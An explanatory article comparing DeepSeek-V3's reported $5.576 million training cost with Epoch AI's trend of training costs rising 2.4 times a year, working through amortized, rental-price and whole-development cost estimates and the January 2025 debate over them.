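# DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost and Epoch AI's trend of rising training costs

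## What Epoch AI measured in 2024

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training an AI model, which goes mainly to computing, had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 among the models that used the most computing. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for its model DeepSeek-V3, about one-seventh of the $40 million that Epoch had estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. Some commentators concluded that Epoch's trend was wrong, and that forecasts of AI progress based on such trends were wrong too. Much of the dispute is about which costs each figure includes.

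### Training runs, compute and money

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text the model produces. Developers set the parameters through training, in which chips process an enormous body of text and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers make many smaller runs to test ideas, and some large runs fail. The final training run produces the released model.

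Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google uses its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A GPU-hour, or chip-hour, is one chip in use for one hour. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Epoch AI, so each day of training took 600,000 GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. A faster chip performs the same number of FLOP in fewer hours. Epoch AI's table of models lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, from 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, almost 70 times as many.

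Forecasters track the cost of the largest training runs because money buys compute, and models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Ajeya Cotra, for example, published a forecast in 2020 of when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to the forecast, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford it. That date depended on better algorithms, cheaper computation and developers' willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that spending on a single run would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, also extrapolates compute, and names continued growth in investment as the largest uncertainty.

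Cost grows more slowly than compute because chips improve. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Fortune (2024) that compute requirements were growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so training costs were roughly tripling each year.

A limit on money could therefore slow AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially if investment dried up. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled such a slowdown. They measured progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this task length. They converted OpenAI's spending projections into FLOP by running Epoch's cost method in reverse. Under those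 projections, agents reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 on the existing trend. The model treats compute for experiments as the bottleneck in research, which rules out rapid acceleration from AI systems automating researchers' work.

### Amortized cost of the final run

Cottier and colleagues calculated the 2.4-times trend from the cost of electricity and the amortized cost of hardware, meaning the part of the hardware's value that a training run uses up. A company can reuse its chips for later models, so charging the whole purchase to a single run would overstate its cost.

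The calculation starts from the acquisition cost, which is the up-front price of the chips, the servers that hold them and the networking. Where the researchers had only the price of a bare GPU, they multiplied it by about 1.64 for the server and then by 1.23 for the network between servers. Google does not sell its TPUs, so for those they took a figure between an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, which came to roughly $5,000 a chip. Two formulas then give the hardware cost of the run:

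Value per chip at the start = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The 0.14 is the rate of depreciation, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. It comes from an earlier estimate of how fast GPUs were improving in performance per dollar, on the reasoning that an old chip loses value as better ones appear. Since 10 to the power 0.14 is 1.38, a chip's value falls by 28% a year. For GPUs, depreciation starts 90 days after release, to allow for delivery. The bracket in the second formula uses the 8,760 hours in a year to convert chip-hours into chip-years. Multiplying 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, gives a continuous rate of 0.32 a year.

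The second formula is an approximation based on chip-hours, which the researchers could usually work out from the training compute. Calculating depreciation exactly would require the length of the run and the number of chips, and developers often disclose neither. The error is small for short runs. For a year-long run, the formula puts depreciation at 32% of the hardware's value instead of the exact 28%, but the median run of known length lasted about 33 days.

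A rough calculation for GPT-4 illustrates the method. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 including its share of the server and network, so 25,000 of them cost about $770 million. OpenAI finished the training in August 2022. If it began that spring, about 1.75 years after the chip became available, the hardware had by then kept 57% of its value, or $435 million. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, the run took 62 million GPU-hours, or 104 days, and used up 9.2% of the remaining value, which is $40 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimate, which includes electricity, is also $40 million. They calculated the electricity cost from the chips' rated power, the share of it that chips draw in practice, an allowance for cooling and the industrial price of power. Electricity averages 9% of amortized cost across the models.

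The trend covers only frontier models, which Epoch defines as those among the ten with the most training compute at the time of their release. The researchers took them from a database of notable models and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against time. In the revised paper, the regression covers 41 models and gives growth of 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version, from May 2024, covered 45 models and gave the same central figure. The result changes little if the top three, five or twenty models are used instead of the top ten, or if the depreciation rate is varied within its margin of error. Excluding models trained on TPUs has a larger effect, raising growth to 2.9 times a year in the first version.

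Epoch AI chose models for its sample by how much compute went into training them, regardless of their abilities. The trend therefore describes what developers spend on the largest training runs. It does not measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which can fall while spending on those runs rises.

### Rental-price cost

A simpler calculation multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting the chip from a cloud provider. DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure this way. For each model, Cottier and colleagues looked up the relevant chip's price at the provider the developer most likely used, on the nearest date with an available price. By default, they used the rate for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from providers suggested that large customers pay well below the list price.

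Cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as amortized costs. Most frontier developers own their chips or have private agreements with a provider, so public rental prices probably overstate what they pay. The rental-based estimates grew at nearly the same rate as the amortized ones, by a factor of 2.5 a year in the revised paper, which is some evidence that the trend does not depend on the details of depreciation.

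The choice of method can greatly change the estimate for a single model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, for which Epoch supplied the rental-price estimates, gives $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The amortized estimates are $40 million and $30 million, which make GPT-4 the more expensive of the two. Google makes its own TPUs and avoids Nvidia's markup, and Epoch estimates that the TPUs had lost about half their value by the time Google trained Gemini Ultra on them.

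### Total development cost

Neither calculation includes the work before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. These estimates cover the final run, experiments, failed attempts and research staff.

To account for experiments, Epoch AI multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this factor is limited but consistent. Meta's team estimated the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. About 63% of the compute used to develop BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, went to smaller models. The smaller published versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, and the true figure is almost certainly higher because OpenAI did not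 publish its failed runs.

Staff costs required more guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of full-time hours on the project, and multiplied by the project's length and by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including equity. On this basis, staff made up 29–49% of total development cost, hardware roughly half to two-thirds, and energy 2–6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to between a fifth and a third. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, which they suspect is too high because Google's paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

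The headline trend, growth of 2.4 times a year, covers only the cost of final training runs and excludes experiments and staff. Epoch has no trend for total development cost because four models are too few to support one.

### GPT-4 on each measure

The estimates for GPT-4 show how far apart the measures lie.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
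| Rental-price cost | Chip-hours of the final run at a cloud price | $78 million |
| Amortized hardware, whole development | Hardware value used up in the final run and all experiments, without staff | $90 million |
| Acquisition cost | Buying the chips, servers and networking outright | $800 million |

All four figures describe the same model, but the highest is twenty times the lowest. Amortized cost is the relevant figure for comparing training runs. A company that wants to enter the field but cannot rent enough chips needs funding closer to the acquisition cost before it has a product to sell.

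### The extrapolation to 2027

If training costs grow 2.4 times a year from $40 million in March 2023, they reach $1 billion at about the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organizations could then pay for the largest runs. The date is uncertain. With the same starting cost, the ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate give dates of spring 2026 and late 2027. Starting from the rental-price figure of $78 million, with growth of 2.5 times a year, gives the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had an amortized cost of $500 million.

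The extrapolation also assumes that someone will keep paying for the training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) called investment a key potential bottleneck in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the study. They wrote that developers will struggle to raise the capital unless investors believe that the returns justify the cost.

The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. By the researchers' own reckoning, an amortized cost could be three or four times too high or too low if the developer used GPUs, and five times if it used TPUs. They could check their figures against reported costs for just two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of about $2 million, compared with a rental-price estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate of $700,000. For BLOOM, the project's budget and energy records suggest the final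 run cost about $1.2 million, between the amortized estimate of under $1 million and the rental-price estimate of about $2 million. Both amortized estimates were low, and Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that if their estimates are generally too low, the first billion-dollar training run would come sooner than they project.

Epoch AI lists other limitations. The data come from what developers choose to publish, and the estimates leave out the cost of data-center buildings and training data. The trend may not hold for models outside the frontier, and hardware or software could become more efficient in ways that past data do not predict.

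## What DeepSeek reported in December 2024, costed by Epoch's method

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and described its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

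| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, V3 learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Context extension lengthened the passages the model can handle, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. In post-training, DeepSeek used example answers and reinforcement learning to bring the model's responses closer to what people want. The three stages together took the equivalent of 57 days on all 2,048 chips. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, so the hours include no work repeated for that reason.

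DeepSeek also wrote that the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect. These experiments can be large. Before using 8-bit arithmetic in V3, for example, DeepSeek trained two smaller models with it, each on about a trillion tokens, and compared the results with 16-bit training. Going by DeepSeek's figures for compute per token, the larger comparison used roughly 8% as much compute as V3's pre-training. The total also omits the development of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which supplied some of V3's post-training data. The $5.576 million is therefore a rental-price cost for the final training run alone.

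The $2 price is reasonable for late 2024. TechSpot reported that, after a steep fall in prices, servers with eight H100s rented for 75,000 yuan a month in China, or $1.77 per GPU-hour. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* dates the fall to 2024 and gives rents of 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month for the start of that year. (The article gives these rents per card, but apparently means per eight-card server.) At those earlier rents, V3's GPU-hours would have cost $8–12 million. Cyberport, a technology campus in Hong Kong, listed eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month in its *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024). At that price, about $7 per GPU-hour, V3's hours would have cost about $20 million, though a customer renting 2,048 chips would expect to pay much less than the list price.

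### Why the run needed little compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that most of the network consists of small parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a routing component scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each of these layers also has one expert that every token uses. Epoch AI calculated that the selectable experts across the 58 layers hold 653 billion of the parameters.

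Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for working out how to adjust the parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so one of V3's size, trained on the same text, would have needed 18 times as much compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than Epoch's estimate for any earlier model in its cost table.

Mixture-of-experts models are difficult to train well. If the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the rest get little training and some chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven routing, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every step, the training program lowered the adjustment for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few.

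Communication between chips was a bigger difficulty. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel between chips and back. Epoch AI estimated that if all of this traffic crossed the network between servers, delivering tokens to their experts would alone take 11 days, and all the transfers together could easily take longer than the 55 days of pre-training. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and sent it only once to each server before passing it along the faster links inside. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of text while exchanging data for another. With these measures, most of the communication took place while the chips were computing.

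DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and because they share a scale, one unusually large value can ruin the rounding of all the others. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up intermediate results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In experiments on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

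V3's well-known attention mechanism, multi-head latent attention, lowers the cost of using the model more than the cost of training it. While generating text, a language model stores some numbers for every earlier token, and V3 compresses them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. To save memory during training, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. This helped it avoid splitting single operations across several chips, which would have been slow over the H800's restricted links.

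Training Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog post on V3's release. Epoch AI estimates Llama's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between eleven and twelve times V3's. Dividing compute by GPU-hours gives almost the same speed for both models, about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. So 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling brought DeepSeek's chips up to the speed that Meta had reached with a simpler kind of model, and V3 took fewer GPU-hours almost entirely because its training required fewer operations. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama.

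### Whether the hours are plausible

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some commentators suspected that the company had understated V3's cost. Epoch AI tested this by asking whether the reported hours were enough for the reported training. The compute for pre-training is

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This comes to 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumed DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the H800, which can perform 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and concluded that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak. DeepSeek's engineers later specified that they used the faster SXM version, which peaks at nearly 2,000 trillion, so the true figure is closer to 17%.

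If DeepSeek had left out a large share of the hours, its chips would appear to have run improbably fast. A utilization of 17% or 23% is unremarkable, and Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting. Epoch thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and attributed this to communication between the model's experts.

In a later DeepSeek paper, Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, within 0.2% of the number reported in December. They also broke down the 20 seconds that each training step took. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that the company's figures are consistent.

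Another reason for doubt was that V3 seemed too good for its compute. Llama 3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, used about twice as much compute and scored clearly worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Llama 3 70B lacks many of V3's architectural improvements, and DeepSeek may also have had better data.

Outsiders cannot verify some of the inputs. They can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but not the tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek described the tokens as high-quality and diverse but, as Willison pointed out, did not otherwise document them. Epoch AI accepted the reported 14.8 trillion, noting that it was in line with other models of this scale. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the GPU hours in the same proportion, the calculated utilization would be the same.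 There is no sign that it did, and 14.8 trillion is believable given the figure of 15 trillion for Llama 3.1-405B.

### V3's amortized cost

Epoch AI's table of training costs does not include V3, but DeepSeek published enough to estimate the model's amortized cost by Epoch's headline method. The estimate below is a new calculation from published figures, and Epoch AI has not endorsed it.

V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours equal 318 chip-years. At Epoch's depreciation rate of about 32% a year, the run used up the value of roughly 103 chips, or 5% of the cluster. The remaining step is to estimate an H800's value when training began.

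Servers with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan at launch, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. That is about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Epoch's usual allowance for networking raises it to $43,000. (Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a network of this size, $4,390 per chip, is about half of that allowance and would bring the total to just under $40,000.) Nvidia released the chip on March 21, 2023, according to Technical City's *H800 SXM5*, a page of specifications. Cottier and colleagues assume by default that training ends 60 days before publication, which would put the start of V3's run at about the end of August 2024. Allowing 90 days for delivery, the hardware had by then depreciated for 1.2 years and kept 68% of its value, or close to $30,000 per chip. The hardware cost of the run is then

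318 chip-years × 0.32 per year × $30,000 ≈ $3.1 million.

Energy adds little to the cost. Epoch assumes that chips draw 75% of their rated power and that cooling and power distribution add 25%. On those assumptions, the H800s, rated at 700 watts each, used about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $150,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Counting the rest of the server, as Epoch does, could nearly double that. The table uses $0.2 million for energy and shows how the result depends on the value of a chip.

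| Value per chip at the start of training | Hardware | Hardware and energy |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2.1 million | $2.3 million |
| $30,000 | $3.1 million | $3.3 million |
| $45,000 | $4.6 million | $4.8 million |

The highest value is plausible. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an analysis from shortly after the release, uses a market price of $30,000 for an H100. If that price is for the chip alone, applying Epoch's multipliers for the server and network, and then depreciation, gives $41,000. Faster depreciation does not change the conclusion either. At the highest rate Cottier and colleagues tested, more than twice their usual one, V3's hardware comes to $4.2 million.

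All of these results are below $5.576 million, so Epoch's headline method probably gives V3 a lower cost than DeepSeek's own figure. This is expected, since a rental price also has to cover the provider's building, staff and profit. For the two methods to agree, DeepSeek would have had to pay about 3.5 million yuan for each eight-chip server. That is possible, because H800s sold for as much as 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each during the 2023 shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China*. Epoch AI would not have used such a price, because its method takes the earliest one available, but DeepSeek has not disclosed what it paid. According to Interconnects, it is not clear whether the company owned the chips or rented them.

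The popular comparison between $5.576 million for V3 and $40 million for GPT-4 therefore mixes a rental-price cost with an amortized one, and the resulting ratio of about seven understates the gap. GPT-4 cost about twelve times as much as V3 when hardware is amortized ($40 million and $3.3 million) and fourteen times as much at rental prices ($78 million and $5.6 million).

### Cost per unit of compute

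Dividing each cost by training compute gives the cost per operation. DeepSeek's figure comes to $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's amortized estimates come to $1.9 million for GPT-4 and $1.3 million for Llama 3.1-405B (estimated at $50 million in total). V3 falls between the two, but this comparison again mixes rental prices with amortized costs. The next table compares the models under each method separately, using the $30,000 case for V3's amortized cost and DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour for Llama's rental cost.

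| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortized cost per 10²⁴ FLOP | Rental-price cost per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $1.9 million | $3.7 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $1.3 million | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.0 million | $1.7 million |

DeepSeek paid about as much per operation as Meta did. The difference between $1.0 million and $1.3 million is well within the error of the amortized estimates. Each operation cost perhaps twice as much for GPT-4 as for V3, largely because OpenAI used an older generation of chips. V3 was cheap mainly because its training used less than a sixth as many operations as GPT-4's and less than a tenth as many as Llama's.

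### V3's rank by compute

Epoch's trend covers only the top ten models by compute, and the regression in the revised paper stops at the end of 2023, so it could not have included V3. V3 would not have qualified for an updated regression either, because Epoch's cost table contains 13 models from before December 2024 that used more compute, from Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Gemini Ultra at 5.0 × 10²⁵. Ten of the 13 used more than twice as much as V3.

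Even the compute estimates in records that Epoch AI labels "Confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three, so the order of the models closest to V3 could easily be wrong. But V3 would have to move above at least four of the 13 models ranked ahead of it to enter the top ten. Its true rank is probably lower than fourteenth, because the table has no models from Anthropic and none from OpenAI between GPT-4 and V3, although both companies released large models in that period.

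V3's cost was not unusual for a run of its size. In February 2024, ten months before V3, ByteDance and Peking University published MegaScale, a system for training on very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the model in the table trained with MegaScale took 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3, at an amortized cost of $3 million. V3 stood out for its performance, which DeepSeek measured as comparable to GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

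## The objection of January 2025 and the replies

AI researchers noticed V3's cost as soon as DeepSeek published it. On December 26, 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model "on a joke of a budget", according to Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, but Karpathy wrote in the same post, which Willison also quoted, that this level of capability "is supposed to require" clusters of about 16,000.

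Most people heard of the figure a month later. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and the company's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. NBC DFW reported this as the biggest one-day loss for any American company.

By then many commentators were giving $6 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had reported that figure for V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the better answers. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts this extra training at about $1 million. Epoch AI took the number of questions and attempts per step from an earlier DeepSeek paper, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, confusing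 the two models changes the total only slightly.

### The case against rising costs

Olson (2025), in *China's AI, DeepSeek, could deep-six Silicon Valley*, compared the $6 million with Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and wrote that the tech giants' spending now "looks like a giant waste". Olson added that the money had been of some use but was no longer enough on its own. The venture investor Tunguz (2025), in *DeepSeek shows AI startups can now outpace the tech giants*, also suggested that the giants may have wasted billions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) credits Chinese engineers with upending the assumption that advanced models need massive computing power.

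The psychologist Marcus, in *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*, put V3's training cost at roughly one-fiftieth that of previous models. That fraction is too low by Epoch's figures. Even Gemini Ultra, at $191 million in rental prices, cost only 34 times as much as V3, and Llama 3.1-405B cost eleven times as much at DeepSeek's hourly price.

None of these writers cited Epoch's paper. They were arguing against a general belief that better AI requires ever more money. More than a year later, Grogan (2026) connected DeepSeek's cost to Epoch's trend in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He cites the growth rate of 2.4 times a year and calls DeepSeek's result "a structural refutation of the cost narrative", though he too attributes the $6 million to R1 rather than V3. He compares it with Amodei's April 2024 projection that a frontier run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026,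 and finds that DeepSeek spent about a thousandth as much. But Amodei was projecting the cost of the largest runs in those years, and V3 was a smaller run from 2024.

Epoch's trend gives a fairer and still very large gap. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, at an amortized cost of $40 million, so the costliest run of December 2024 should have cost about

$40 million × 2.4^1.75 ≈ $185 million.

The projected $185 million is 33 times DeepSeek's figure, with a range of 24 to 46 times across Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate. Using the same accounting method for both costs widens the gap to 56 times if both are amortized (about $3.3 million for V3) and 70 times if both are at rental prices, so the difference in accounting does not explain the gap. However, the $185 million is an extrapolation for the most expensive model at that date, and V3 was not among the ten largest models by compute.

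### Three conclusions

Commentators drew three conclusions from the gap, and each needs different evidence.

The boldest version of the objection is that top capability no longer requires rising spending. This would be true only if V3 matched the best models of its time and spending more on the same design brought little improvement. V3 was usually compared with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. By the time of the stock market fall, OpenAI had also shown results for o3, which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, judged significantly more capable than R1. As for the second condition, DeepSeek released no larger version of V3 to show whether more compute would have helped.

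V3's reported training time is also close to what standard formulas for training compute predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses such formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design needs 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported. This is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek trained V3 with much less compute than a model of its design normally needs. The formulas don't predict performance, however, so V3 could still be unusually capable for the compute it used.

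Grogan instead attributes the earlier rise in costs to cloud companies investing in AI developers, which then spent the money on those same companies' computing, so neither side had much reason to economize. In his view, the barrier to competitors was "a pricing structure, not a technical floor". V3 gives little support to his claim about prices, because DeepSeek saved money by using fewer operations rather than by paying less for each. American developers may still have used more operations than they needed, but V3's training cost alone cannot establish that.

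A second conclusion is that investors will stop funding larger runs, which they could do even if those runs still produced better models. A company might spend $1 billion on the best model in the world and lose the money because a rival offers one nearly as good at a much lower price a few months later. Marcus expected this kind of trouble, arguing in *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply* that price wars threatened the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic more than they threatened Nvidia. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning* that DeepSeek's success was "a gut check" for the venture firms that had funded the developers' growth.

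This conclusion bears most directly on Epoch's extrapolation, which assumes that someone keeps paying the rising costs. The conclusion holds only if investors expect too little return from a lead of a few months to justify the expense. The fall in Nvidia's shares shows that on one day in January many shareholders feared lower demand for chips, but it is weak evidence of what developers and their backers would do over the following years.

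The third conclusion is about forecasts. In *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption*, Sullivan (2025) wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have collapsed the assumption that massive computing power is the only route to artificial general intelligence, or AI that is better than humans at most tasks. That would undermine a compute-based forecast that assumed each level of ability always takes the same amount of compute, but Cotra's forecast allowed for better algorithms. V3 could still show that such a forecast underestimated how fast algorithms improve. Correcting that error would make the forecast date earlier, because developers would need less compute to reach the same ability. The date would become later only if investors also cut their spending by enough to outweigh this effect.

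Karpathy had praised V3's budget but did not think compute had become less important. Sullivan quotes him as saying he would "never bet against compute" as the long-run limit on achievable intelligence, both for final training runs and for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

### What the figure leaves out

The most common reply was that $5.6 million covers only a small part of what DeepSeek spent. According to The Tribune's *DeepSeek looks fantastic but not a miracle*, analysts at the research firm Bernstein wrote that DeepSeek did not "build OpenAI for USD 5M". MacroBusiness' *Deepseek. Don't panic!* (2025) shows that they did not object to using the $2 rental price in the calculation, but noted that it left out other costs.

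Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on open language models at the research institute Ai2, had tried to estimate those costs soon after V3's release. He thought DeepSeek had tested its ideas on thousands of small models, and that these pre-training experiments had probably used 2–4 times as much compute as the reported total. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to work out how to post-train Tülu 3. He also counted 139 technical authors on V3's paper, whose combined pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. He estimated that running DeepSeek for a year, including chips and electricity, cost around $500 million, though Chinese costs were very uncertain.

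These omissions refute the claim that DeepSeek built its model for $6 million, but they don't invalidate a comparison with Epoch's headline trend, which also leaves out experiments, staff and the full purchase price of the hardware. Adding those costs to V3 alone would bias the comparison against V3 and still not close the gap. At $2 per GPU-hour, Lambert's estimate for experiments comes to $11–22 million, which would raise V3's cost to $17–28 million. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, excluding experiments, and the extrapolated figure for December 2024 is $185 million.

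A fairer comparison adds the missing costs to both models. Epoch AI puts the cost of the hardware used in GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total for the models Epoch studied, which implies a total of $140–190 million for GPT-4. Multiplying V3's amortized cost by 2.2, Epoch's usual factor for experiments, gives about $7 million. If V3's 139 authors each spent a fifth of a year on it, at the American pay that Epoch assumes, staff add $9 million, for a total of $16 million.

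The staff estimate is uncertain. DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, according to Patel and colleagues, so many of the authors may have worked on V3 for most of the year. If all the authors worked on it full-time at American pay, the total would be $53 million. The table uses both totals and adds the purchase price of V3's chips.

| What the cost covers | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
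| Final run, amortized | $40 million | $3.3 million | 12 |
| Final run, at rental prices | $78 million | $5.6 million | 14 |
| Whole development, with staff | $140–190 million | $16–53 million | 3–12 |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million | $60–100 million | 8–13 |

The last row assumes that each of V3's 2,048 chips cost $30,000–50,000, including its share of the server and network. Its total is the one to compare with GPT-4's acquisition cost. V3 was several times cheaper than GPT-4 on every measure.

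### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the whole fleet

The largest estimates in the debate came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, had already told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred from China. Patel and colleagues corrected this. The Hopper generation of chips also includes the H800 and the much slower H20, which Nvidia made for China after the export rules tightened. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the $1.6 billion covers 60,000 chips, including 30,000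 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, but excludes the developers' salaries.

DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it. The two companies use them for trading, research and inference (running finished models for users) as well as for training. V3's final run used 318 chip-years, about 0.6% of what 50,000 chips provide in a year. It ran on 2,048 chips, or 4% of the Hopper fleet. A total of $1.6 billion for 60,000 chips implies an average price of about $27,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips would have cost $55 million, close to the bottom of the range in the table.

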